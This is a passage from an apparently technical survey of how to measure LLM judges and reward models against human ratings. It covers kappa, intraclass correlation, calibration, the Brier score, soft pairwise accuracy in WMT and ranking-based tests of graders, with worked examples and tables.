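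The fraction is 1 only if both sets of labels have the same average and the same spread. P and Q use the same six labels as people, so their fraction is 1. R's labels have the right average but compress the scale, with a standard deviation of 1 compared with 2.16 for the human grades. This makes the fraction 0.76 and reduces 0.93 to 0.71. James describes the concordance correlation coefficient, a measure for continuous ratings that penalises differences in average and spread in the same way. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) also shows that kappa and correlation are equal for predictions fitted to maximise kappa, which have the same spread as the true labels.

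The last row follows *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) in defining distance as the number of steps between two labels in the ordered list. R's two labels, -1 and +1, are two points apart by value but only one step apart, because the example has no zero. R therefore seems to compress the scale even more, and its kappa falls to 0.47. If the researcher added an unused zero to the list of labels, its kappa would return to 0.71 without any change in the judgements.

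The choice of distance can also decide which grader looks better. Suppose R answered +2 and -2 instead of +1 and -1. Its kappa would rise to 0.92 if distance were measured by label value, above P's 0.86, but would be 0.87 if distance were counted in categories, below P's 0.94. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports both the weights and the rule for measuring distance. A high weighted kappa also doesn't prove that a grader recognises preference strength. The altered R reaches 0.92 while still giving every preference the same size, because that size is now close to the human average.

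### Would the judge pass as another annotator?

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) treated each of 54 LLM judges as another rater. Three expert annotators and the judges compared 1,994 generated answers with reference answers. Each annotator scored every answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and each judge's score was the average of its results from two prompts.

A judge first needed a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 judges passed. Han and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because a judge could correlate perfectly with people and still be systematically harsh. They then calculated Cohen's kappa between each judge and each annotator, and compared each judge's average with the average kappa between annotators, which was 0.801. They called a judge "human-like" if it was within one standard deviation of the human average, and "super-consistent"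 if it was more than one standard deviation above it.

Twenty-seven judges passed both steps. The four super-consistent judges were Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Bagel 34B, with kappas from 0.804 to 0.813. The 23 human-like judges included GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Another nine judges, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-5-chat, passed the correlation test but not the kappa test.

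The human baseline is not entirely clear. Only five judges had a kappa of 0.801 or more. The second step used a human average that varied with the judge under test and was nearer 0.78, based on the published scores. As a result, Qwen2.5-32B passed with a kappa of 0.753 while Mixtral 8x7B failed with 0.754. The standard deviation also comes from only three pairs of annotators, so a different third annotator could have changed which judges passed.

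The results also give little support to the claim that correlation is insufficient. All 27 judges that passed had a correlation of at least 0.826, and none of the other 27 exceeded 0.823. Raising the correlation threshold to 0.825 would have selected the same judges without calculating kappa. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly found that Pearson, kappa and alpha gave broadly similar patterns. Kappa did separate some weaker judges, such as Qwen2.5-7B (0.53) and Nemotron-Mini-4B (0.62), which both had a correlation of 0.67. None of this tests preference strength directly, because the labels describe single answers.

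Other researchers test whether a judge could replace an annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) argue in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that a kappa or a correlation alone isn't enough to decide whether replacement is justified. Their test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the judge matches the remaining annotators about as well as the omitted one did. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea in *AltRA-Test* to data in which different people label different items. They replace one of three human labels for each item with the judge's label and recalculate Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if there is statistical confidence that disagreement (one minus alpha) has grown by no more than a tenth.

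With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and data set. The number rose to 95 when each judge used its best prompt. One data set, CIFAR-10H, has known correct labels for its images, so Omar and colleagues could check the pass or fail verdicts against the judges' accuracy. Nine combinations of judge and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

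This check is good evidence that the test works when a correct label exists, but preferences are harder to test. Most of the data sets in which people compared generated outputs had a human alpha below 0.2. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when the human alpha fell below 0.1, because agreement was already so low that the judge could barely reduce it. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

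Agreement also depends on whose labels the judge has to match. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. A kappa against human labels is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the annotators.

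### The effect of the grading scale

The choice of labels could affect how well a grader reproduces human labels. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026) by having 12 graduate students and six LLM judges score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0-5, 0-10 and 0-100. Students and judges could give fractional scores on every scale, so the 0-5 scale was not necessarily coarser than the others.

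Li and colleagues averaged the human scores and the LLM scores for each item, then calculated the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation between the two averages. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0-5 scale, 0.840 on 0-100 and 0.805 on 0-10. The average error, as a share of the scale's range, was also smallest on 0-5, at 11.1%. They conclude that 0-5 gives the best agreement overall.

The 0-5 scale's lead over 0-100 is small for 150 items, and the scale came first on only four of the six benchmarks. The 0-100 scale was best for rating how similar two sentences are, and 0-10 was best for MT-Bench. Agreement also varied widely between tasks, which the pooled figures don't show. On the 0-5 scale, it was 0.905 for sentence similarity but only 0.582 for summaries and 0.517 for MT-Bench's open-ended answers, which most resemble the outputs in preference data. These figures are for the average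 of six judges. Across all tasks, single judges ranged from 0.596 for Mistral 7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues chose the intraclass correlation over Pearson's because it penalises differences in the average and spread of scores. For summaries, they report a relatively high correlation but a much lower intraclass correlation, so the two can differ in practice, although they barely did in *Judge's Verdict*.

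### When one label dominates

The most common complaint about kappa is that it can be very low when two raters almost always agree. *From Judgments to Issues*, a 2026 study in which an LLM summarised Italian tax-court decisions, contains an extreme case. Two tax-law experts rated the form of 28 summaries from 1 to 5. They gave 78.6% of the summaries the same rating and never differed by more than one point, yet their weighted kappa was -0.11. The study treats this as a failure of kappa and prefers Gwet's AC2, a related measure that estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.98 on the same ratings.

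The published averages show that one expert gave four summaries a 4, the other gave a 4 to two different summaries, and both gave everything else a 5. Kappa is negative because the experts did not agree at all on which summaries were slightly worse, and AC2 is high because they agreed that nearly all were excellent. Both numbers are correct. The high AC2 is evidence that the summaries are good, but the negative kappa is a reason for caution about using the ratings to choose between them.

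The same effect makes kappas from different data sets hard to compare. Suppose a judge only has to say whether a pair is a tie, and it recognises 90% of ties and 90% of real preferences. The same judge has a kappa of 0.80 if half of the pairs are ties but 0.43 if 95% are. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends averaging the judge's accuracy on each label, which gives 0.90 in both cases. It covers labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", and notes that pairwise comparisons produce balanced labels anyway. That is true of which response people prefer, but labels for how strongly they prefer it can still be unbalanced, since a test set can consist mostly of slight preferences.

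Some researchers respond by leaving kappa out, as *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) does for its deliberately unbalanced test sets. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) instead reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha. Reporting all three measures is better for graded preferences, as long as the researcher also shows how often people and the grader used each label.

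The intraclass correlation has a similar weakness when items differ little in quality. In the grading-scale study, the judges' average error on the 0-5 scale was smallest on MT-Bench, at 8.5% of the range, yet MT-Bench had the lowest intraclass correlation of any benchmark.

### Harmless offsets and fixed thresholds

The other main objection is that these measures penalise errors that don't affect any choice. If a judge scores every answer one point higher than people do, its weighted kappa and absolute-agreement intraclass correlation fall, although it still selects the same answers. Subtracting one answer's score from the other's also removes the offset, so for graded preferences it matters only if people and the judge rate each answer separately.

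Offsets do matter when a developer compares scores with a fixed threshold, for example to block any answer that scores below 60. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B scored answers 23 points higher than people on average, and Qwen2.5-7B 9.5 points higher. With the same threshold, these judges would let through answers that people would reject. Compression causes a similar problem for graded preferences. If a developer replaces an old answer only when R rates the new one at least "better" (+2), the developer would never replace one, even though R always picks the answer people prefer.

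This is a good reason to check labels as well as correlation, but an offset is one of the easiest faults to correct. The developer can subtract the offset from the judge's scores or move the threshold, and can likewise stretch a compressed scale. Collot and colleagues advise choosing the threshold on labelled data separate from the test set.

Removing the offset doesn't guarantee good decisions at the threshold either. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, GPT-5.4-mini's average score was within 0.01 points of the human average and its scores correlated with human scores at 0.76, but its kappa for pass/fail decisions was only 0.60. A developer who relies on a threshold should therefore measure agreement on the resulting decisions, while one who only compares answers can report the offset and the difference in spread separately from the correlation.

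## Comparing the grader's confidence with people's

Some researchers want to know whether a grader's confidence matches the level of agreement among people. They think it should be high when nearly everyone prefers the same response and low when people are split. By that standard, a grader that strongly favours one response when people split five to five has made a mistake, but pairwise accuracy misses it because it leaves out tied pairs.

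People's confidence is the share of votes that one answer receives when two answers to the same prompt are compared. For two whole systems, it is the result of a significance test on many answers, and this test measures something quite different from a vote share. WMT has compared systems with such a test since 2024.

### Probabilities and vote shares

An LLM judge that compares two answers already assigns a probability to each verdict. For a grader that scores answers separately, the Bradley-Terry formula turns a score difference into a probability, so a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The researcher compares this probability, p, with the share of people who prefer the first response, v, counting each tie as half a vote. Two penalties are common:

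squared error = (p - v)²

log loss = -(v × ln p + (1 - v) × ln(1 - p))

The average squared error over all pairs is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts.

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A. One grader gives A a probability of 0.72 and another gives it 0.99. Both pick A, so they are equally accurate, but their squared errors are 0.0004 and 0.084, and their log losses are 0.61 and 1.39. The log loss can't reach zero here because people disagree, and even a grader that gave A exactly 0.70 would get 0.61.

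Log loss has no upper limit, so it penalises extreme confidence much more heavily than squared error does. If the second grader gave 0.9999 instead of 0.99, its squared error would rise only from 0.084 to 0.090, but its log loss would double to 2.76. A few such pairs can dominate the average. But Bradley-Terry training minimises log loss on single votes, so log loss on new votes tests a reward model on the task it was trained to do.

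Both penalties also work when each pair has only one vote, as in most preference data. If q is the share of all people who would prefer A, the expected squared error against a single vote is:

(p - q)² + q(1 - q)

The last term is the same for every grader. In the example, it is 0.21 with one vote per pair and 0.07 with three. With one vote, the two graders would average 0.2104 and 0.2941, and the gap between them would not change. Single votes are therefore enough to compare graders on the same pairs if there are many pairs. But a Brier score of 0.21 is hard to interpret by itself, since a perfect grader could get it on divisive pairs and a mediocre one on easy pairs.

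These measures sometimes give a better score to a grader that picks the wrong answer. A grader that gave A a probability of 0.45 would pick B, yet its squared error of 0.0625 is lower than that of the grader that gave 0.99. This makes sense if the developer uses the probability to decide which pairs to send to a human reviewer, because a value near 0.5 would flag the pair, but less sense if the developer just keeps whichever answer the grader picks.

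Even if the vote share measures preference strength, it may be a poor target because voters can be wrong. If 60% of voters miss a factual error and choose the answer that contains it, a grader that notices the error and confidently prefers the other answer gets a bad score.

### The effect of the scale

Multiplying all of a grader's scores by a positive number can change its squared error and log loss, but not its accuracy or correlation. To see how much this matters, suppose that in the six-pair example, nine in ten people prefer the better response in the pairs graded 3, eight in ten in the pairs graded 2, and six in ten in the pairs graded 1. The table gives the average squared error of each of the three imaginary graders.

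| Grader | Original scores | Scores multiplied by five | Best rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.040 | 0.134 | 0.020 |
| Q | 0.176 | 0.333 | 0.081 |
| R | 0.017 | 0.067 | 0.016 |

On the original scores, R comes first because it always favours the right response and gives it a moderate probability, 0.73. If R's developer had multiplied its scores by five, R would make the same choices but with a probability of 0.993, and its error would be 0.067, worse than P's original 0.040. The comparison between P and R therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units.

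A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all of a grader's score differences by one number, chosen to minimise the loss on human votes. The last column uses the best number for each grader on these six pairs, though a real study should fit it on separate data. Scaling removes most of R's lead over P. R's remaining error comes from being equally confident about every pair, while P's comes mostly from picking the wrong response in the two closest pairs. The best number for Q leaves it almost undecided on every pair.

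Rescaling is appropriate for measuring how much information a grader's scores contain. A developer who will use the grader's probabilities unchanged should measure the error without rescaling.

### Calibration error

A grader is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. Among all the pairs to which it gives 0.80, for example, people should prefer the first response 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort the pairs into bins by the grader's probability, often ten bins of equal width, and compute the expected calibration error:

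calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |average probability in bin b - share of first-response preferences in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b, and n is the total. If the grader's average probability in a bin is 0.95 but people prefer the first response in only 80% of those pairs, the error for that bin is 0.15.

A low calibration error doesn't show that a grader can distinguish good answers from bad ones. If the researcher lists every pair in both orders, a grader that always outputs 0.5 has an error of zero.

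Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out within a bin. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from weather forecasting. Two different forecasts both include a 30% chance of rain, but it rains on 20% of days after one and on 40% of days after the other. The 30% matches the average but is wrong for both forecasts. Similarly, a grader could give 0.70 to pairs with a vote share of 0.90 and to equally many with a share of 0.50. Its calibration error would be zero, but its average squared error would be 0.04, so the Brier score detects a fault that calibration error misses.

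For graders that rank several answers at once, calibration on pairs isn't enough. Thies and colleagues describe three items whose six possible orders are all equally likely. A model gives a probability of 1/3 to one order, 1/3 to its exact reverse, and 1/12 to each of the other four. For every pair, it correctly gives each item a 0.5 probability of ranking above the other, but its probability for two of the complete orders is twice what it should be.

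Calibration on pairs can also disappear when a researcher converts pairwise predictions into one score per item. Thies and colleagues tested this on film ratings and on survey answers about political parties. A method that predicted each pair separately was well calibrated, but calibration was poor once they fitted a single score to each item from those predictions. A developer who turns a judge's pairwise probabilities into Bradley-Terry scores should therefore recheck the calibration.

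Like the Brier score and log loss, calibration error depends on the scale of the scores. It also depends on the researcher's choice of bins, which the other two measures don't use.

### Calibration and accuracy in reward models

Thies and colleagues also measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each prompt has four responses, one of them correct. They used the Bradley-Terry reward models on the benchmark's leaderboard, leaving out two models with a different training method and the category of prompts with several correct answers.

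To turn four scores into probabilities, they used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items:

P(response i is best) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + e^(s_3) + e^(s_4))

The paper gives this formula for reward models with r in place of e^s, which is correct only if r already stands for the exponential of the model's raw score. The researchers then put the probabilities for all four responses into ten bins and computed the calibration error.

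Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. The correlation was strong but imperfect, and it was strongest for the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, it was strongest for safety and "focus", which tests whether a model can detect off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is less informative in these last two categories because a small slip can make an answer completely wrong.

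In principle, calibration and accuracy could be much less closely related. A model that gives each of the four responses a probability of 0.25 has a calibration error of zero, because exactly a quarter of the responses are correct, but it can't choose between them. A model that always gives the correct response 0.40 and the other three 0.20 each is right every time, but its calibration error is 0.30. Multiplying its scores by ten would reduce that error to less than 0.01 without changing any of its choices. The formula doesn't guarantee the strong correlation on RewardBench 2, so that correlation is a real finding about current reward models.

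RewardBench 2 has correct answers instead of vote shares, so calibration there means that a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. The study therefore doesn't show that these models are less confident where people are divided. The evidence from actual votes is less encouraging, since the reward model that Zhang and colleagues tested was confident about pairs that most annotators called a tie.

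One possible response is to train several reward models together. Halpern and colleagues did this in 2025 work cited by Thies and colleagues. They aimed to make the models' combined prediction match the distribution of annotators' preferences. If 70% of people preferred A, the combined prediction would then favour A with a probability of about 0.70.

### From answers to whole systems

Good practice when comparing two translation systems is to check whether the difference in their average scores could be due to chance. Brian Thompson and three colleagues argue in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* that a grader should therefore reproduce people's confidence in each comparison as well as the winner. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, takes that confidence from a paired permutation test:

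1. Compute the difference between the two systems' average scores on the same set of texts.
2. For each text, swap the two systems' scores with a probability of one half, then compute the difference again.
3. Repeat the second step 1,000 times.
4. Let p be the share of repetitions in which the difference is at least as large as the original one.

If random swaps often produce an equally large difference, the original difference could easily be due to chance. A p near 0 is strong evidence that the first system is better, a p near 1 is strong evidence that the second is better, and a p near 0.5 means the scores don't show which is better.

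The same test works for graded preferences, where swapping two responses reverses the sign of the grade. Suppose people compare two chatbots on four prompts and give grades of +3, +2, +1 and -1, for a total of +5. Four grades can have 16 combinations of signs, and three of these give a total of +5 or more, so p is 3/16, or 0.19. If people had reported only which response was better, each grade would be +1 or -1 and the total would be +2. Five of the 16 combinations give +2 or more, so p would be 0.31. In this example, recording preference strength makes the evidence for the first chatbot stronger.

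The researcher runs the test once on the human scores and once on the grader's scores for every pair of systems, then takes the average of:

1 - |p_human - p_grader|

The table compares this with plain pairwise accuracy for a single pair of systems.

| Human p | Grader p | Plain accuracy | Soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |
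| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

If the value is 0.01 for people and 0.40 for the grader, the grader picks the right system but is much less confident than people are, so it gets 0.61 instead of 1. If the values are 0.45 and 0.55, people and the grader disagree, but neither has a clear preference, so the grader gets 0.90 instead of 0. This addresses Macháček and Bojar's complaint that Spearman penalised swaps between nearly equal systems too heavily. It also avoids Pearson's problem with outliers, because p always lies between 0 and 1, however bad a system is.

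### Finer distinctions between graders

Plain pairwise accuracy can take only a few values when there are few systems. The 2022 English-German data had 14 systems, which make 91 pairs. Thompson and colleagues compared 21 graders on these data and found only 11 different accuracies, with five graders sharing the same one. Soft pairwise accuracy gave each grader a different value.

Soft pairwise accuracy also found more differences between graders than plain accuracy did. Across six datasets from 2022 and 2023, it produced on average 31% more statistically significant differences and 40% more clusters, which are groups of graders that share a rank. Its values were similar to those of plain accuracy, but its ranking of graders changed less when the researchers removed some of the translation systems.

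Thompson and colleagues conclude that plain accuracy is soft pairwise accuracy with added noise from rounding each p to 0 or 1. The results support this, but they don't prove that soft pairwise accuracy measures the right thing. Ranking graders by their average score would also be very stable, and it would have nothing to do with human judgement. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true ranking of the graders, so their tests can show only that one measure is more precise than another.

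The 2025 contest gave similar results. Lavie and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy as the official measure for systems and compared it with plain accuracy. The two values differed by no more than 0.013 for all but three graders, and GPT-4.1 got 0.849 on both. The credit that graders lost for being unsure of correct choices roughly equalled the credit they gained on close calls that they got wrong. Taking confidence into account hardly changed which graders scored well, but it made the ranking more precise, dividing the graders into 20 clusters instead of 10. The grader that saw only the source text got 0.509, a useful baseline for the other results.

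WMT had announced a ranking by correlation for 2026, but it kept soft pairwise accuracy for systems, according to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models. For single texts, WMT replaced tie-aware accuracy with Pairwise Difference Pearson, which, as its name suggests, correlates differences between the scores of two translations. The report reproduces the official results for eight language directions, and the table shows some of them.

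| Grader | Pairwise Difference Pearson, single texts | Soft pairwise accuracy, systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| GEMBA-poly | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.426 | 0.724 |

chrF, which only counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, is far behind Gemini 3.6 Flash on single texts but only 0.034 behind it on systems. GEMBA-poly, an LLM-based grader, does worse than COMET-22 on single texts and better on systems. A high soft pairwise accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a grader can judge individual answers.

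The measure is also used in speech translation. The *Speech Translation Metrics track* at IWSLT, the annual conference on spoken language translation, uses it for whole systems and Kendall's tau-b for single texts.

### The effect of sample size

The main weakness of soft pairwise accuracy is that it uses p-values, which depend on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. A tiny difference can be highly significant if people judge enough texts, and a large one can be uncertain if they judge only a few.

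The next table shows how the score for one pair of systems changes with the number of texts. Average differences are in standard deviations of the differences on individual texts, and the scores use a normal approximation to the permutation test. In the first case, people and the grader prefer the same system, people by 0.20 standard deviations and the grader by only 0.05. In the second, they prefer different systems, each by 0.10.

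| Number of texts | Same winner, different sizes | Opposite winners, equal sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 400 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| 1,600 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

As the number of texts grows, both columns approach plain accuracy, which is 1 when the grader and people pick the same winner and 0 when they pick opposite winners. With 10,000 texts, the grader gets full credit even though the difference it finds is only a quarter as large as the one people find. With 25 texts, the measure barely distinguishes between a grader that agrees with people and one that doesn't. Results from test sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and soft pairwise accuracy can't show whether a grader gets the size of a difference right. A researcher interested in size could directly compare the differences measured in standard deviations, because these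 don't grow with the number of texts.

When two systems are equally good, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and more data doesn't make it settle near 0.5. If the human and grader p-values were unrelated, the grader would average 0.67 on such pairs, while a grader that always gave 0.5 would average 0.75. In practice, people and the grader score the same translations, so a good grader's p should tend to move with the human p, which would raise its score.

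A grader may also lose credit for being more consistent than people. Suppose both rate the same system higher, but the human scores vary so much from text to text that their p is 0.16, while the grader's steadier scores give 0.001. The grader gets only 0.84, even if it measures the same difference more precisely. In *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored the same translations from 0 to 100, and their scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 points over ten runs of an LLM-based grader. This compares different people with repeated runs of one grader, so it doesn't show how often graders lose credit this way, but it suggests that human uncertainty is partly noise that a grader shouldn't have to reproduce.

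The test also assumes that a system's score is the average of its scores on individual texts. This isn't true of BLEU or chrF, which combine counts from the whole test set. Lavie and colleagues used averages for them anyway and acknowledged that this is technically incorrect.

Finally, the choice of systems affects soft pairwise accuracy as much as it affects plain accuracy. Shayegh and colleagues divided the errors that expert translators had marked in the 2023 and 2024 WMT data into errors of meaning and errors of fluency. They treated each set of errors as a grader and compared it with the overall human score. Errors of meaning had an average soft pairwise accuracy of 0.94 and errors of fluency 0.76, partly because the systems in the contest differed more in meaning than in fluency. When they substituted artificial systems that differed mainly in fluency, the values became 0.71 for meaning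 and 0.78 for fluency. A grader that judges fluency well could therefore rank above or below one that judges meaning well, depending on which systems the organisers include.

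## Judging a grader by the ranking it recovers

When developers use a grader to rank models or texts, its verdict on one pair matters only for how it affects the ranking. Brocai and Becker argued in September 2026 that researchers should therefore judge such a grader by the ranking it produces. They fit Bradley-Terry scores to the grader's verdicts and correlate the resulting ranking with a human one.

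They consider pairwise accuracy a poor substitute because it weights all pairs equally, whether the two items' hidden scores are close or far apart. They think mistakes on close pairs mostly cancel out, while mistakes on far pairs damage the ranking.

### Why mistakes on close pairs cancel

Their argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two hidden scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that the better item wins. The odds are the chance of a win divided by the chance of a loss, so for a gap of Δ:

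log P(better item wins) - log P(better item loses) = Δ

Reversing a verdict therefore changes the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model explains the verdicts, by exactly the size of the gap. For a gap of 0.2, a verdict contributes -0.60 if the stronger item wins and -0.80 if the weaker one does, so a win for the weaker item is hardly surprising. For a gap of 2.2, the contributions are -0.11 and -2.31, and a win for the weaker item is strong evidence of a mistake.

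But a more surprising mistake doesn't necessarily move the ranking further. If every item is compared with every other item once, Bradley-Terry gives the same ranking as counting wins. Any mistake then moves one win from the better item to the worse one, however large the gap between them. Mistakes on far-apart pairs matter more because of how they add up.

Suppose a judge compares all 21 pairs of seven texts, from A (the best) to G (the worst). The table shows how many wins each text gets.

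| Judge's mistakes | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The six pairs of neighbours | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The six pairs furthest apart | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the judge gets all six neighbouring pairs wrong, each text from B to F loses a win to the text just below it and gains one from the text just above it. The ranking stays the same except for a tie at each end. If the judge gets the six widest pairs wrong, the top texts only lose wins and the bottom texts only gain them, so all seven end up with the same number of wins. Accuracy is 71% in both cases.

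Brocai and Becker describe the same effect when they say that far-pair errors push an item's score in one direction and compress the scale. But close-pair errors cancel only if they are spread evenly. A judge that favoured the same text in every close pair would move that text up the ranking.

### A simulation with 60% agreement

Brocai and Becker simulated items with normally distributed hidden scores and drew the human winner of each pair at random, using the Bradley-Terry probabilities. They then simulated judges that each picked the human winner in exactly 60% of pairs but differed in which pairs they disagreed on. As more of the disagreements fell on pairs whose hidden scores were far apart, the correlation between the judge's ranking and the true ranking dropped sharply.

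The result also held when the simulated human followed the true order more strictly and when the hidden scores were evenly spread. But 60% agreement is close to guessing, and as agreement rose, the judges' rankings became more alike because they all approached the correct order.

The differences were also smaller when judges chose at random on close pairs instead of choosing the item people rejected. Real judges are probably more often unsure about a close pair than reliably wrong about it, so the main simulation may exaggerate the effect.

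### Six judges on two sets of texts

In the experiment with real judges, Brocai and Becker measured self-consistency, which is how often a judge gives the same verdict after the two texts swap places. They used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and 200 student essays that people had rated from 1 to 6. The six judges were small models from the GPT-5.4, Ministral 3 and Gemma 3 families.

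A judge could be very inconsistent and still rank fairly well. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings had almost the same Spearman correlation with the human ranking, 0.68 and 0.69.

Brocai and Becker then tested whether more consistent judges produced better rankings, separately for the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in human scores and the quarter with the largest. The last column of the table shows their results, and the other two show the same calculation for each set of texts, using their published figures.

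| Consistency measured on | School texts | Essays | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close pairs | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Far pairs | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The finding about far pairs holds in both sets. The finding about close pairs depends on the school texts, because consistency on close pairs was a good guide to ranking quality on the essays. There are also only 12 data points, two from each of six judges. Even if we treat the points as independent, the rough 95% intervals overlap, at 0.67 to 0.97 for far pairs and -0.38 to 0.72 for close pairs.

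Self-consistency also differs from agreement with people. A judge that always preferred the longer text would be perfectly consistent but might rank badly. The experiment didn't measure how often the judges matched human verdicts on single pairs, so Brocai and Becker's claim about human agreement rests on the simulation.

Other studies have compared agreement and ranking directly, with mixed results. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that a simple word-matching method ranked models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did, despite agreeing with people much less often. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* was meant to confirm that judges with low agreement with people still rank systems well. In that study, five LLM judges compared 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems, all with human votes from Chatbot Arena.

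| Judge | Cohen's kappa, single verdicts | Kendall's tau, ranking of systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |

The researchers had predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67. No judge with a higher kappa produced a worse ranking, so agreement on single verdicts was also informative here. The kappas are low partly because the study left out human ties but counted the judges' own ties as disagreements. Five judges are too few to establish whether kappa predicts ranking quality, and Luna, the weakest, ran with its reasoning turned off.

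### When the systems are nearly equal

A developer often compares two versions of the same model, so a grader may only need to rank two systems of similar ability. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, argue that the usual tests of graders hide poor performance on such pairs because they compare systems of very different ability, which are easy to rank.

They examined eight automatic evaluations, including AlpacaEval, in which an LLM compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed reference model. They first calculated Kendall's tau between each evaluation's ranking and Chatbot Arena's. Then they recalculated it using only pairs of systems whose scores on that evaluation differed by less than a small margin, chosen to match the size of the improvements that recent papers report.

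| Evaluation | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.869 | 0.196 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.319 | 2 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.207 | 2 |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 0.384 | 2 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.076 | 2 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.349 | 0.5 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.869 means the evaluation orders about 93% of pairs as people do, and a tau of 0.196 means about 60%. A two-point gain on length-adjusted AlpacaEval is therefore only weak evidence that people would prefer the new model. When Xu and colleagues widened the margin to ten points, tau rose to 0.730.

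Unlike Brocai and Becker, Xu and colleagues define close pairs by the grader's own scores, so these pairs can include systems that people rank far apart. This definition suits a developer who sees a small gain and wants to know whether to believe it, but it doesn't show how well a grader detects differences that people consider small.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, selected pairs by human ratings instead, and left out pairs whose ratings had overlapping confidence intervals so that the human order was fairly certain. Agreement still fell sharply as the systems became more similar. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, tau fell by about 0.25 when they kept only pairs within roughly 40 points on Chatbot Arena's scale, where a 40-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons. Human uncertainty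 therefore can't fully explain the low correlations.

Comparing every system with a single reference model causes part of the problem. If the reference is far better than two systems, it beats both on most prompts, so the comparisons give little evidence of which of the two is better. This happens even with human votes. When Xu and colleagues ranked systems using only the Chatbot Arena votes that involved one reference model, the correlation with the full ranking was between 0.40 and 0.58, depending on the reference. WildBench, which combines comparisons with three reference models, did better, with a tau of 0.455 for pairs within two points. However, it needs three times as many comparisons, and mixing references in AlpacaEval without adding comparisons brought no consistent improvement.

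In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues tried 22 models as the reference on Arena-Hard's 750 prompts. They compared each resulting ranking with one based on comparing every pair of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau was 0.957 when the reference was the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B but 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest model.

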